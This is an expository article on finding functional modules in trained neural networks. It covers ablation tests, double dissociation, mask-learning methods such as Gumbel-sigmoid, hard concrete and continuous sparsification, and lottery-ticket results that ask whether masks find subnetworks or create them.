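# Functional Modules and Subnetworks in Trained Neural Networks

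## What counts as a module in a neural network

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which connect simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values of other neurons by the weights on its incoming connections, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. Neurons usually sit in layers, with the input at one end, the output at the other and hidden layers in between. Training changes the weights in small steps until the outputs match a set of examples. The engineer chooses the layers and the examples but doesn't specify what each weight should do. A trained network may therefore solve its task with separable parts that each do an identifiable job, or every weight may contribute to every part of the task. Researchers disagree about which is more common, and much of the disagreement comes from defining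 modules differently.

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained a small network to either add or multiply two two-digit numbers and return the last two digits of the result. Given 27 and 85, it should return 12 for addition and 95 for multiplication. Each of the four input digits has ten neurons, exactly one of which is on, and two more input neurons specify the operation. The twenty output neurons encode the two digits of the answer in the same way. Addition and multiplication share all the digit inputs and all the outputs, so any separation between the two operations must lie in the weights between the input and output neurons.

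A subnetwork is a subset of a network's weights, used with all other weights set to zero. A binary mask specifies the subset by multiplying each weight by one to keep it or by zero to remove it. A network with N weights has 2^N possible masks, far too many to try them all, so Csordás and colleagues train the mask itself while the weights stay frozen.

### Structural and functional modules

A structural module is a group of neurons with strong connections to one another and weak connections to the rest of the network, whatever the group computes. Researchers can find one from the weights alone. A functional module is a part of the network responsible for an identifiable task or subtask, such as the weights that carry out addition, so finding one requires a task and a measure of performance.

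*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) describes the ideal case, in which the two notions coincide. Every subtask is necessary for the overall task, and each is performed by a single group of neurons that does nothing else. The arithmetic network would fit this description if one group of hidden neurons added, another multiplied, and neither could replace the other.

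Real networks are modular only to a degree, and *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) quotes a definition by Hod Lipson that allows for degrees. A chunk of the system has a local function if the effect of any element *a* inside it on performance barely changes when an element *b* outside it changes. With *L* as the network's error, this means the second derivative ∂²L/∂a∂b is near zero for all such pairs. If a small change to an "addition" weight has very different effects depending on the state of the "multiplication" weights, the function of the addition chunk is not local.

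The labels "structural" and "functional" cause confusion. Lange and colleagues classify the work of Csordás and colleagues as structural modularity because it examines weights rather than activations. Csordás and colleagues call their own definition functional because they use a task to select the weights. Their usage is clearer, since a structural module can be found without any task.

Structure without function is easy to produce. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a network from two halves of 100 neurons each, with dense connections inside each half and a fraction *p* of the possible connections between them. Each half saw its own handwritten digit. The network had to return one digit or the other depending on whether both were odd or both even, so the halves needed to exchange only a single bit. Béna and Goodman measured the structure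 with a standard score, Q, which compares the share of connections that fall within groups with the share that random wiring would give. For two equal halves it reduces to

Q = ½ · (1 − p) / (1 + p),

which runs from 0 for full connection to ½ for complete separation. At Q = 0.35, where about 18 per cent of the possible cross-connections exist, three different measures found little or no specialization of each half on its own digit. Two of the measures began to rise only above Q = 0.49, when fewer than one in a hundred cross-connections remained.

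In a follow-up with halves of 25 neurons, Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, again found only weak specialization at Q above 0.4. These are toy networks on a purpose-built task, so they cannot show how often structural modules lack specialized functions in large models. They do show that functional specialization cannot be inferred from structural modularity alone. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) likewise notes that, in deep networks more generally, separating modules in the architecture does not guarantee that they take on meaningful roles.

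A network can also have functional modules without structural ones. Suppose every neuron in one hidden layer of the arithmetic network connects equally strongly to every neuron in the next. Suppose also that half of these connections, scattered evenly, serve addition and the other half serve multiplication. The connection strengths would not divide the neurons into groups, but deleting the addition connections would stop only addition.

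Functions can also be separable when they share neurons. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) studied recurrent networks trained on eleven cognitive tasks. Recurrent networks feed their activity back into themselves at each time step. In one version of these networks, removing selected neurons did not separate two unrelated tasks, but removing selected directions in the joint activity of all the neurons did.

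### Ablation, sufficiency and necessity

Ablation means removing or replacing part of a network to see what performance is lost. An experimenter can set weights to zero, silence whole neurons, or overwrite a neuron's value with one recorded on a different input. The result depends as much on what remains as on what is removed, which is why researchers use two different tests.

A subset of a network's weights is sufficient for a task if the network is about as accurate with only that subset as with all its weights. The subset is necessary if removing it makes accuracy fall far below that of the full network. The experimenter chooses the thresholds for both. Csordás and colleagues test sufficiency with a trained mask that keeps only the subset, and necessity with the same mask inverted, so that it deletes exactly those weights.

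The two tests run on different networks and can disagree. Suppose the arithmetic network contains two complete copies of an adder. Each copy is sufficient for addition, but neither is necessary, because the network can still add using the other if one is deleted. Csordás and colleagues suspect similar redundancy in one of their oversized networks, which has four layers of 2,000 neurons and may have combined several alternative pathways to the same answer.

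Redundancy of this sort also affects how to interpret a trained mask. A search that rewards small masks will tend to keep one copy of the adder and drop the other. Every weight in the remaining subnetwork may be necessary for that subnetwork to add, even though the full network could still add without it. Csordás and colleagues describe the trained mask as showing "the module necessary to perform the target function", but in the terms above, the mask shows that the module is sufficient, and testing whether it is necessary requires the inverted mask.

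The reverse case, a part that is necessary but not sufficient, is more common in everyday machines. A car needs its ignition key, but the key alone cannot move the car. In the arithmetic network, the weights leading out of the two neurons that specify the operation are such a part. Without them the network cannot tell a request for a sum from a request for a product, but on their own they carry no digits and compute nothing. The weights into the output neurons are also necessary but not sufficient, and multiplication needs them as much as addition does. Being necessary for addition therefore does not by itself make a part the addition module.

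### Double dissociation

A stronger test compares two parts and two tasks. If removing part A harms addition but not multiplication, and removing part B harms multiplication but not addition, the result is a double dissociation. The test comes from the study of brain damage. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* traces the practice of inferring separate modules from a double dissociation to Hans-Lukas Teuber in 1955. It describes two patients with reading problems. One could read every regular and invented word he was given, but only 47 per cent of irregular words. The other could read 90 per cent of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. Many researchers took the pair as evidence that the brain has two routes for reading, one that looks words up and one that applies rules.

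Both halves of the test matter. If deleting a random tenth of the weights spoils multiplication but leaves addition intact, multiplication may be the more demanding task. The masks of Csordás and colleagues kept 3.8 times as many weights for multiplication as for addition. A second lesion with the opposite effect would make this difference in demand a much less plausible explanation.

Two damaged networks can show opposite patterns of impairment even when the tasks do not rely on separate parts. Bullinaria describes one such case, which neuropsychologists call a resource artefact. If addition and multiplication draw on a common resource in different ways, light damage may leave addition ahead of multiplication, while heavy damage may leave multiplication ahead. In a resource artefact, the more heavily damaged network does worse on both tasks, whereas in a convincing double dissociation each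 damaged network beats the other on one of them.

Chance can also produce double dissociations. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* presents a network with a single mechanism in which apparent double dissociations occur in the tails of a bell curve. Among many lesions, a few happen to impair one task more and a few the other. An experimenter who reports only those few will seem to have found modules even where there are none. Hod and colleagues guard against this by comparing each group of neurons with random groups of the same size from the same layer.

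A harder problem comes from *Double dissociation without modularity* (Plaut, 1995), which damaged a network in various places. The network pronounces words by way of their meaning and has no separable components, yet it showed a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words. *Commentary on Thomas* attributes this to the number of features in a word's meaning. Concrete words have more features in this model, so they make better use of the recurrent connections and depend less on the feed-forward connections, which run from spelling to meaning. Damage to the feed-forward connections therefore hurts abstract words more, while damage to the recurrent connections hurts concrete words more. The lesions did find two parts that work differently, but neither is a module for abstract words or for concrete words, because both kinds of word use both parts.

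Bullinaria regards this as a dispute more about terms than results. He holds that damage to a fully distributed network generally produces only single dissociations, unless the network is so small that individual neurons act as modules. But he also describes an exception, in which damage spread across a whole network produced a strong double dissociation between common irregular items and rare regular ones. A double dissociation that survives comparison with random lesions is therefore good evidence that two functions depend differently on two parts. Determining whether each part does only one job requires further tests, including tests of sufficiency.

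### Neurons or weights

All these tests require deciding what the parts are made of. Most early searches grouped neurons. Csordás and colleagues object that neurons can be mere "wires" for transmitting information, while the weights do the computing. On this view, two computations can share a neuron without sharing any of the weights that perform them.

Their example is the LSTM, a recurrent network with gates, which are neurons that control how much information passes through. The current input and the network's previous state can each operate a gate through their own weights, but an analysis by neurons shows one shared gate and not the two separate sets of weights. The problem is clearer in the arithmetic network, where every sum and product leaves through the same twenty output neurons. The two operations look entangled at that layer, and silencing one of those neurons would damage both,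 even if entirely different weights produce the two answers.

Defining modules by weights also has drawbacks. Csordás and colleagues used layers of 800 neurons, and two such layers have 640,000 weights between them. A search that can switch each weight on or off can more easily assemble a subnetwork that the intact network never used as a unit. Separate weights also do not guarantee separate computations, because when two sets of weights feed the same neuron at the same time, their contributions add up and can interfere with each other. Lange and colleagues, who group neurons by their behaviour, doubt that strict borders between modules are always desirable, because distinct functions often need to share information. For example, knowing what an object is helps to locate it.

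### Why researchers looked for modules

Modules are appealing partly because engineers can analyse and repair the parts of a modular system separately, and recombine them. In a trained network, modules would make interpretation easier, because someone who could isolate the module for addition could study it without understanding everything else. Modules could also protect against catastrophic interference, in which training a network on one task makes it worse at another. If addition and multiplication use disjoint weights, further training on one need not harm the other.

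The more ambitious hope is that modules will help a network generalize. Csordás and colleagues give the example of a network that must compute both a·b and (c + d)·e, with a, b, c and d drawn from the same range. If the network uses one multiplier for both expressions, that multiplier also receives the larger numbers produced by c + d. It therefore learns from more data and can compute a·b over a wider range than it could have learned from the a·b examples alone.

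Neural network researchers first took up this question in studies of vision. Primates identify objects and process spatial information in different pathways, and Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn (1989), in *Why are “What” and “Where” Processed by Separate Cortical Visual Systems?*, investigated the reason computationally. In their 1991 work on task decomposition, Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and Andrew Barto had the system learn the division itself. Jacobs and Jordan describe a later version in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*. One of nine objects appears at one of nine places, and the system must report either what it is or where it is. Three "expert" networks, with 36, 18 and no hidden neurons, each produce an answer, and a gating network sets how much each answer counts. During training, each expert's weights change in proportion to the probability that it produced the correct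 answer. An expert that does slightly better on a kind of example therefore learns more from it, and soon becomes the one that handles it.

In every simulation, one of the larger experts learned the "what" task, and the expert without hidden neurons learned the "where" task, which is simple enough with these images to need no hidden neurons. One large expert could have learned both tasks, or the two larger experts could have learned one each. Jacobs and Jordan thus showed that training can assign tasks to suitable parts of a network, but they had divided the network into those parts beforehand. Their work left open whether an ordinary network forms such parts by itself. Csordás and colleagues observe that designers of modular architectures have often assumed it does not.

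### The questions inside "is it modular?"

Asked of an ordinary trained network, "is it modular?" covers several questions, and a yes to one does not settle the others.

- Specialization is the degree to which different functions use different weights or neurons. Do addition and multiplication have weights of their own?
- Reuse concerns a single function needed in several places. If a network must compute both a + b and c + d, do the same weights perform both additions, or does it learn to add twice?
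- Composition concerns how parts combine. Does the network compute (c + d)·e by passing the result of an adder to a multiplier? Csordás and colleagues keep this apart from reuse, since a network could chain the two operations correctly and still hold a second adder for use elsewhere.
- Clusterability is a question about structure alone: how well does the graph of weights divide into groups with strong internal and weak external connections? Measures such as the normalized cut, or n-cut, answer it without reference to any task.
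- Stability is the degree to which a repeated search, with another random seed or other data, returns the same module. A low score need not mean that the search is faulty. If a network holds two copies of an adder, one search may return the first copy and the next search the second, and both will have found a subnetwork that adds.

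## Finding a subnetwork by learning a binary mask

To find out whether addition and multiplication have their own weights, researchers must first identify the weights each operation uses. Csordás and colleagues search for them by training a mask with gradient descent, the same method used to train the network. Gradient descent computes how the loss, the error on a batch of examples, would change if each adjustable number changed slightly. It then moves every number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

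### The procedure

The first step is to train the network on the full task. For their main arithmetic experiment, Csordás and colleagues trained a five-layer feed-forward network, with 2,000 neurons per layer, for 20,000 steps, until it was almost perfect at addition and multiplication. They then froze the weights and trained a mask for one target task, such as addition, by showing the network only addition problems for another 20,000 steps. For multiplication, they trained a new mask on the same frozen weights.

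The target task is normally a subset of the original training examples. The network can already solve these examples, so the mask doesn't need to give it any new ability.

A mask contains only zeros and ones, which leaves no room for small steps. Each weight therefore gets a real number *l*, its logit, which sets the probability of keeping the weight:

p = σ(l) = 1 / (1 + e^(−l)).

A logit of 0 means a probability of 0.5. Every weight starts with a keep probability of 0.9, or a logit of about 2.2, so the search begins with a nearly intact network and mostly removes weights.

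At each training step the program draws two random numbers, U₁ and U₂, between 0 and 1 for each weight and computes

s = σ( (l − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ ).

This formula is the Gumbel-sigmoid. The inner logarithm is random noise centred on zero, and the temperature τ controls how close *s* tends to come to 0 or 1. Csordás and colleagues set τ to 1. The result is a fraction that varies smoothly with the logit, and the next formula rounds it:

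b = [ 1(s > 0.5) − s ]_stop + s.

The term 1(s > 0.5) equals one if *s* is above one half and zero otherwise. When the network computes its answer, the two copies of *s* cancel and *b* is exactly 0 or 1. When the program computes gradients, it treats the bracketed term as a constant, so *b* appears to change at the same rate as *s*. This is called the straight-through estimator. Without it, the gradient would be zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change in *s* rarely changes the rounded value.

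The rounded value equals one with probability exactly σ(*l*). It is one when *l* exceeds log(log U₁ / log U₂), or equivalently when U₁ > U₂^(e^*l*). For a given U₂, this happens with probability 1 − U₂^(e^*l*), and averaging over U₂ gives 1 − 1/(e^*l* + 1) = σ(*l*).

The network then runs with each weight multiplied by its own *b*, and gradient descent adjusts the logits to minimize

loss on the target task + α · Σ l.

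The second term, the sparsity penalty, lowers every weight's logit unless the target task pushes it back up. The final mask is deterministic and keeps each weight whose keep probability is above one half, removing the rest.

### One weight through one training step

Suppose a weight of 0.5 has a starting logit of 2.197, and the random numbers are 0.6 and 0.3. Their logarithms are −0.511 and −1.204, the ratio is 0.424, and the logarithm of the ratio is −0.857. So s = σ(2.197 + 0.857) = 0.955, which rounds to b = 1, and the weight stays in the network for this step.

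Suppose the loss on addition rises with the masked weight at a rate of 0.2. The masked weight is *b* times 0.5, so the loss rises with *b* at a rate of 0.1. The straight-through estimator uses the same rate for *s*. *s* rises with the logit at a rate of s(1 − s)/τ = 0.955 × 0.045 = 0.043. Multiplying the two rates gives a gradient of 0.0043 for the logit. The penalty adds α, which is only about 0.0000008 with this experiment's settings.

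The gradient is positive, so the logit should fall. Csordás and colleagues use the Adam optimizer, which divides each gradient by its recent size. The first step is therefore about equal to the learning rate, 0.01, regardless of the gradient's size. The logit drops to 2.187 and the keep probability drops from 0.900 to 0.899.

Adam's rescaling also explains how such a tiny penalty can remove weights. If a weight has no effect on addition, its logit's gradient comes only from the penalty, and Adam rescales that gradient into steps of nearly full length. The logit would cross zero after about 220 of the 20,000 steps. If a useful weight happens to draw b = 0, its logit still receives a gradient and can rise again.

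A single draw gives a noisy gradient, so Csordás and colleagues split each batch into four parts, or eight for some harder tasks, and sample a separate mask for each part. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, object that the straight-through estimator also makes the gradient biased because it ignores the rounding. In the example, it assumes that the loss changes at a steady rate as *b* goes from 1 to 0, but deleting the weight might change the loss much more or much less than that rate predicts. Csordás and colleagues accept this bias because, they argue, each gradient passes through at most one such estimator, so errors cannot build up.

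They also argue that the temperature can be chosen freely, because the keep probability doesn't depend on it and Adam absorbs the factor 1/τ. This claim is slightly too strong, because the temperature also changes *s*. At low temperatures, *s* is usually so close to 0 or 1 that s(1 − s) is nearly 0.

### Why the mask must be binary

Rounding each mask value to 0 or 1 makes the method harder, but it stops the mask from rescaling weights, which could build a function that the network never computed. Suppose a neuron adds its two inputs, x + y, with a weight of 1 on each. A binary mask can reduce this to x, to y or to nothing, while a continuous mask can also produce x + y/2 or any other mixture. Across millions of weights, this freedom would amount to retraining the network on the target task, and good performance would be weak evidence of what the frozen weights already did.

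Savarese, Silva and Maire (2019), in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification*, likewise require the final mask to be binary, because otherwise the search also learns the sizes of the weights. A binary mask reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since deleting an input also changes what a neuron computes. A trained binary mask can reach non-trivial accuracy even on a network with random weights.

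Rounding at the end can also go wrong. In most of Csordás and colleagues' experiments, the keep probabilities finished close to 0 or 1, so the final threshold changed little. SCAN, a set of problems in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into a sequence of moves, was an exception. The network represented each word by a long list of numbers, which gave it many redundant routes from the words to its hidden neurons. Each route ended with a low keep probability, so the threshold removed all of these connections.

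For example, suppose any one of ten connections is enough for the task and each has a keep probability of 0.4. At least one of them is present in 99.4 per cent of the samples, so the loss during training is low, but the threshold then deletes all ten. Csordás and colleagues avoided the problem by shortening the lists to 16 numbers per word.

### How the penalty sets the size of the module

The penalty pulls every logit down with the same force, α. A weight survives only if the target task pulls its logit up strongly enough, so a larger α leaves a smaller module. If α is too small, the mask keeps weights that the task doesn't need, and two tasks may appear to share weights when they don't. If α is too large, the mask removes weights that the task needs.

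To choose α, Csordás and colleagues train a mask on the full task, where an ideal mask should barely reduce accuracy. They raise α until accuracy starts to drop, then lower it slightly until the masked network reaches, for example, 95 per cent of its original performance. The same setting worked for arithmetic networks with 800 and with 2,000 neurons per layer, and the results were not very sensitive to its exact value. The learning rate and the number of training steps matter less but still need tuning.

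The size of a module found this way depends on the search settings. "Addition uses 1,000 weights" means only that about 1,000 weights remain at a particular penalty, with a particular loss of accuracy. The sizes of two modules are comparable only if the same settings produced both.

### Two other ways to train a mask

The hard concrete distribution of Louizos and colleagues starts from the same noisy fraction as the Gumbel-sigmoid but turns it into a gate differently. In place of rounding, it stretches the fraction slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and cuts off the ends:

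z = min(1, max(0, s(ζ − γ) + γ)), with γ = −0.1 and ζ = 1.1.

Any *s* below 1/12 becomes exactly 0 and any *s* above 11/12 becomes exactly 1. Between these points the gate is a fraction and has a true gradient, so the method needs no straight-through estimator. A gate at either end passes no gradient from the task for that draw, but Louizos and colleagues don't expect this to matter much, because the noise moves the gate in and out of the middle range.

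Their penalty is also easier to interpret. It is proportional to the expected number of gates that are not zero:

λ · Σ σ( l − τ · log(−γ/ζ) ).

With their temperature of 2/3, a gate whose logit is 0 has a 0.83 probability of being at least partly open, so it counts as 0.83 of a weight. Once a gate is almost certainly closed, the gradient of this penalty with respect to its logit is close to zero. The penalty of Csordás and colleagues has the same gradient for every logit, however low.

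Hard concrete gates can end up between 0 and 1, so using them to find modules in a frozen network requires a further rounding step. After training, Louizos and colleagues remove the noise and set each gate to σ(l)(ζ − γ) + γ, cut off at 0 and 1. A gate with a logit of 0 then equals one half, so the final network may contain rescaled weights. This did no harm for their purpose, which was to shrink a network while training its weights and gates together. In their experiments, each gate controlled a whole neuron or a whole image filter, but gates can also control single weights or the connections between larger components.

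Savarese and colleagues remove chance from the search altogether. In continuous sparsification each weight has a number *s*, which plays the part of the logit, and its mask value is

m = σ(β · s).

The factor β grows exponentially during training, from 1 to 200 in most of their experiments. At the start, a weight with *s* = 0.05 has a mask value of 0.51 and one with *s* = −0.05 has a value of 0.49. Halfway through, when β is about 14, the values are 0.67 and 0.33. At the end they are 0.99995 and 0.00005. A step function then makes the mask binary by setting every positive *s* to one and every negative *s* to zero. For much of the search, though, gradient descent works on a network of rescaled weights.

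This method also has a penalty, λ · Σ σ(βs), but Savarese and colleagues found that changing λ between 0 and 10⁻⁸ made little difference. The starting value of *s* largely determined how many weights survived, probably because the penalty was so weak that when a weight hardly affected the loss, its *s* kept the same sign. A positive starting value therefore tends to leave irrelevant weights in the module, and a negative one tends to remove them.

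Savarese and colleagues compared the two methods by pruning an image classifier, ResNet-20, as far as they could while keeping it within two percentage points of its original accuracy. Continuous sparsification removed 94.4 per cent of the weights, while the hard concrete method removed only 13.6 per cent. They attribute the difference to the hard concrete method's randomness, partly because the masks sampled during training differ from the single mask used afterwards. They also cite *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), in which the hard concrete method could not prune a residual network without reducing its accuracy to chance. Because these experiments tested compression and let the weights adapt to the mask as it formed, they don't show which method best recovers a module from frozen weights.

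Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, nevertheless chose continuous sparsification on this evidence and applied it to frozen networks that had learned tasks with two subtasks. They masked only the weights and left the biases, the constants added to each neuron's sum, in place. For every trained network and subtask, they tried 24 settings, combining two learning rates, four starting values and three choices of which layers to mask. Among the settings whose subnetwork reached at least 90 per cent accuracy on its subtask, they picked the one in which deleting the subnetwork most harmed performance on that subtask relative to the other.

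This rule favours settings that make the subtasks look separate. Lepori and colleagues repeated the search three times with the chosen setting and kept validation and test data apart, which protects against one lucky run. But they chose that setting using a score that is also one of their measures of modularity, so their results describe the most favourable of 24 searches rather than a typical one.

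### Testing necessity with an inverted mask

The inverted mask tests whether a module is necessary by removing it and keeping all other weights, including those used for neither addition nor multiplication. If addition has its own module, the network should fail at addition but still multiply when that module is removed.

The arithmetic network only partly fits this pattern. With the addition mask inverted, the feed-forward version scored 13 per cent on addition and 69 per cent on multiplication. With the multiplication mask inverted, it scored 17 per cent on multiplication but only 20 per cent on addition. The LSTM scored 6 per cent or less on both operations with either mask inverted.

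Addition and multiplication share many weights, especially near the inputs and outputs. The inverted multiplication mask deletes these shared weights along with the weights that only multiplication uses. Addition then loses its connections to the digits and fails, even if the weights that only it uses remain. Its failure therefore does not show that the multiplication module also does the adding. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that the inversion test is limited to modules with entirely disjoint weights. When weights overlap, failure on both tasks shows that the modules are not fully separate, but not whether each also has weights of its own.

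A badly chosen penalty can cause the same collapse. If α is too small, the addition mask includes weights that addition doesn't need, and deleting those extra weights may damage multiplication.

Csordás and colleagues use two variations that reduce the problem of sharing. The first inverts the mask only in the hidden layers and keeps every weight the full task needs in the input and output layers. The second trains a mask on all tasks except one. This removes the weights that only the missing task needs and keeps the shared weights, because the remaining tasks still use them. They apply the second variation to image classifiers, leaving out one class at a time. They keep the output layer's mask from the full task so that the missing class doesn't fail merely because its output neuron has lost its connections.

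### Measuring overlap

Masks for two tasks can also be compared directly, by counting the weights they have in common. Csordás and colleagues use two measures. If A and B are the sets of weights that the two masks keep, then

intersection over union (IoU) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

intersection over minimum (IoMin) = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|).

IoU and IoMin are both 0 when the masks share nothing and 1 when they are identical. The two measures differ when one module is larger than the other. Suppose task A uses 1,000 weights, task B uses 3,800, and the tasks share 800 of these weights. Together they use 4,000 weights, so IoU is 800/4,000 = 0.20. The smaller module has 1,000 weights, so IoMin is 800/1,000 = 0.80.

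Four fifths of task A's weights also serve task B, even though the low IoU suggests that the tasks are mostly separate. If A lay entirely inside B, IoU would still be only 1,000/3,800, or 0.26, while IoMin would be 1. Csordás and colleagues attribute part of the low IoU between addition and multiplication to the larger size of the multiplication module. IoMin has the opposite weakness because it leaves out the 3,000 weights that only task B uses.

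Neither measure accounts for the size of the layer. In a layer of 640,000 weights, two random masks of 1,000 and 3,800 weights would share about six, so 800 shared weights, an IoMin of 0.80, would be strong evidence of common use. In a layer of 4,000 weights, only 200 lie outside the larger mask, so the two masks must share at least 800 and the same IoMin would be no evidence of common use.

Csordás and colleagues found that the amount of sharing between addition and multiplication changed with network size, even among networks large enough to solve the task. Networks too small to learn their task well tend to share more. Csordás and colleagues therefore try not to draw conclusions from overlap alone and rely mainly on how accuracy changes when they apply or invert a mask.

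## Whether a mask finds a subnetwork or creates one

A trained mask that keeps only some of a network's weights and still adds correctly seems to reveal an adder inside the network. The main objection to the method is that the search may have built the adder itself. The argument has three premises:

1. A network with N weights has 2^N possible masks.
2. The search uses examples of the target task and favours any mask that performs it, whether or not the full network works that way.
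3. Among so many subnetworks, some will perform the task even if the full network never does.

If all three hold, a successful mask shows what someone can extract from the weights, which may differ from what the network does with them.

The size of the search space and the use of task examples are features of the method. Premise 3 is an empirical claim, and researchers have tested it on untrained networks with random weights.

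Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, explain by counting why it might be true. Let q be the probability that one particular subnetwork of a random network happens to perform as well as a trained network, and let S be the number of subnetworks. The probability that none of them does is then roughly

(1 − q)^S.

A network of 100 weights has about 10^29 subnetworks that keep exactly 50 of them. Even if only one in 10^20 works, about a billion do. This estimate is an intuition rather than a proof, because it treats the subnetworks as independent although they overlap heavily.

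### Supermasks

Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a randomly initialized network contains small subnetworks that can be trained to match the accuracy of the whole trained network. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), Zhou, Lan and colleagues skipped training the subnetwork. They applied masks directly to random weights and measured accuracy on handwritten digits, where random guessing is right about 10 per cent of the time.

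Zhou and colleagues call any mask that lifts an untrained network above chance a supermask. Random masks left the network at chance. A mask that kept the weights that had grown large in a trained copy of the network scored nearly 40 per cent, and favouring large weights that had also kept their original sign raised the score to 80 per cent.

These masks carry information from a trained copy, but Zhou and colleagues also trained masks directly, learning a keep probability for each weight, much as Csordás and colleagues do. The best of these masks reached 95.3 per cent accuracy on the original random weights, and 97.8 per cent when they also scaled up each layer's remaining weights to make up for the missing ones. Ordinary training of the weights reached 97.7 per cent. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs in ten classes, their best mask reached 76.5 per cent and the trained network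 78.3 per cent.

Ramanujan and colleagues extended the result to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their algorithm gives every weight a score, keeps the highest-scoring 30 per cent in each layer and adjusts only the scores. In a Wide ResNet-50 with random weights, it found a subnetwork of 20.6 million weights that classified 73.3 per cent of the images correctly. A trained ResNet-34, with 21.8 million weights, was equally accurate.

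This match required all the weights in a layer to have the same size, with only their signs chosen at random. With weights drawn from a bell curve instead, the subnetwork scored 67.95 per cent. A fully trained Wide ResNet-50 scores 78.1 per cent.

All these scores come from images outside the training set, so masks on random weights succeed on new examples too. A mask's success on new examples therefore doesn't answer the objection.

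### Why random weights are enough

The strong lottery ticket hypothesis states that a sufficiently large random network contains, before any training, a subnetwork about as accurate as a trained network. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first proof. It shows that for any target network of depth *l* with bounded weights, a wide enough random network of depth 2*l* very probably contains a subnetwork whose output stays within a small error ε of the target's for every input up to a fixed size.

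The required width was enormous because the proof requires individual random connections that closely match each target weight. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (Pensia, Nagle and colleagues, 2020) reduced the width by matching each target weight with a sum of several random numbers.

For example, suppose the target weight is 0.37 and six random connections have weights of 0.82, 0.66, 0.11, −0.14, −0.57 and −0.93. The nearest single weight is 0.11, which misses by 0.26. But a neuron adds up its inputs, so a mask can keep three connections that all carry the same signal:

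0.82 + 0.11 − 0.57 = 0.36.

This misses the target by only 0.01. Six numbers have 64 subsets, and each additional number doubles the count. Finding a subset sum within ε of the target therefore takes a pool of random numbers whose size grows with log(1/ε), whereas finding a single number that close takes a pool of about 1/ε.

In a real network the copies of the signal must pass through intermediate neurons, which is why the random network needs two layers for each layer of the target. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output their sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The proof handles them by building the response to positive and negative inputs separately. For a target with *d* neurons per layer, the random network then needs a width proportional to

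d · log(d·l / ε),

where ε is both the permitted error and the permitted chance of failure. Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata (2020), in *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need*, independently proved a logarithmic bound.

Pensia and colleagues also tried the idea on a trained digit classifier with 397,000 weights. They gave each weight its own set of about 21 random numbers and replaced the weight with the sum of whichever subset came closest to it. Accuracy stayed at 97.19 per cent, though the calculation took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores.

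More recent work covers transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. Their attention mechanism determines how much each word draws on every other word by multiplying the inputs by two weight matrices, called query and key. In *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025) point out that pruning two random matrices and multiplying them can reproduce an arbitrary matrix, which pruning a single random matrix generally cannot do. Attention already contains such a product. They extend the theorem to transformers without normalization layers, although practical language models use these layers.

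The theorems prove that good masks exist, but not that gradient descent will find them. Malach and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can always find the best mask, under standard assumptions about computational difficulty. The supermask experiments provide some of the missing evidence, since their searches did find good masks. Premise 3 is therefore well supported for random networks much larger than the function the mask must produce. Trained weights are not random, but a two-digit adder may be small enough that a search could also build one in a trained network with five layers of 2,000 neurons.

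### Running the same search on a random network

If a search can build a function from unrelated weights, it should succeed about as well in a random network as in a trained one. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) made this comparison with BERT, an early transformer with 110 million weights.

Cao and colleagues wanted to improve on probing, in which researchers train a small classifier on a model's internal activations to see whether they encode, for example, parts of speech. A powerful classifier may learn the task itself, just as training a mask may create a subnetwork rather than find one. Cao and colleagues instead trained a mask over BERT's frozen weights, using hard concrete gates, with one gate per neuron by default. They still trained a classification head, a small final layer that turns BERT's output into an answer. For comparison, they trained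 a conventional probe with one hidden layer and the same kind of head.

They tested the probes on tagging parts of speech, working out which words in a sentence depend on which, and recognizing names. They ran each probe on three versions of BERT. The first was fully pre-trained, the second had random weights in its main layers (the encoder) but kept its trained word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent individual words), and the third had only random weights.

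| Task and probe | Pre-trained | Random encoder | All random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech: mask | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 |
| Parts of speech: conventional probe | 90.25 | 86.53 | 69.16 |
| Dependencies: mask | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 |
| Dependencies: conventional probe | 76.65 | 54.09 | 42.81 |
| Names: mask | 87.94 | 68.09 | 30.83 |
| Names: conventional probe | 84.80 | 69.35 | 53.25 |

A search for a subnetwork that tags parts of speech finds one with 93 per cent accuracy in a trained encoder and one with almost 88 per cent in a random encoder, so the trained encoder accounts for only six points. Cao and colleagues expected a small gap on this task, because a word's part of speech depends mostly on the word itself and the random encoder still receives the same embeddings. For dependencies the gap is 33 points, which is much better evidence that the trained encoder contributes something.

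Cao and colleagues claim that their mask scores higher than the conventional probe on the trained model and lower on random ones. The first claim holds for all three tasks, but the second fails for parts of speech. When only the encoder is randomized, the two probes score within about a point of each other on every task. The mask's one large advantage is its lower score at recognizing names when the whole model is randomized.

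The surviving weights were spread evenly across the layers of the random encoder but concentrated in particular layers of the trained model, with those for parts of speech lowest, then dependencies, then names. Earlier researchers had found the same order by training classifiers on each layer. If the search were creating the subnetworks, there would be no obvious reason for them to follow this order, so the comparison supports claims about which layers encode a task.

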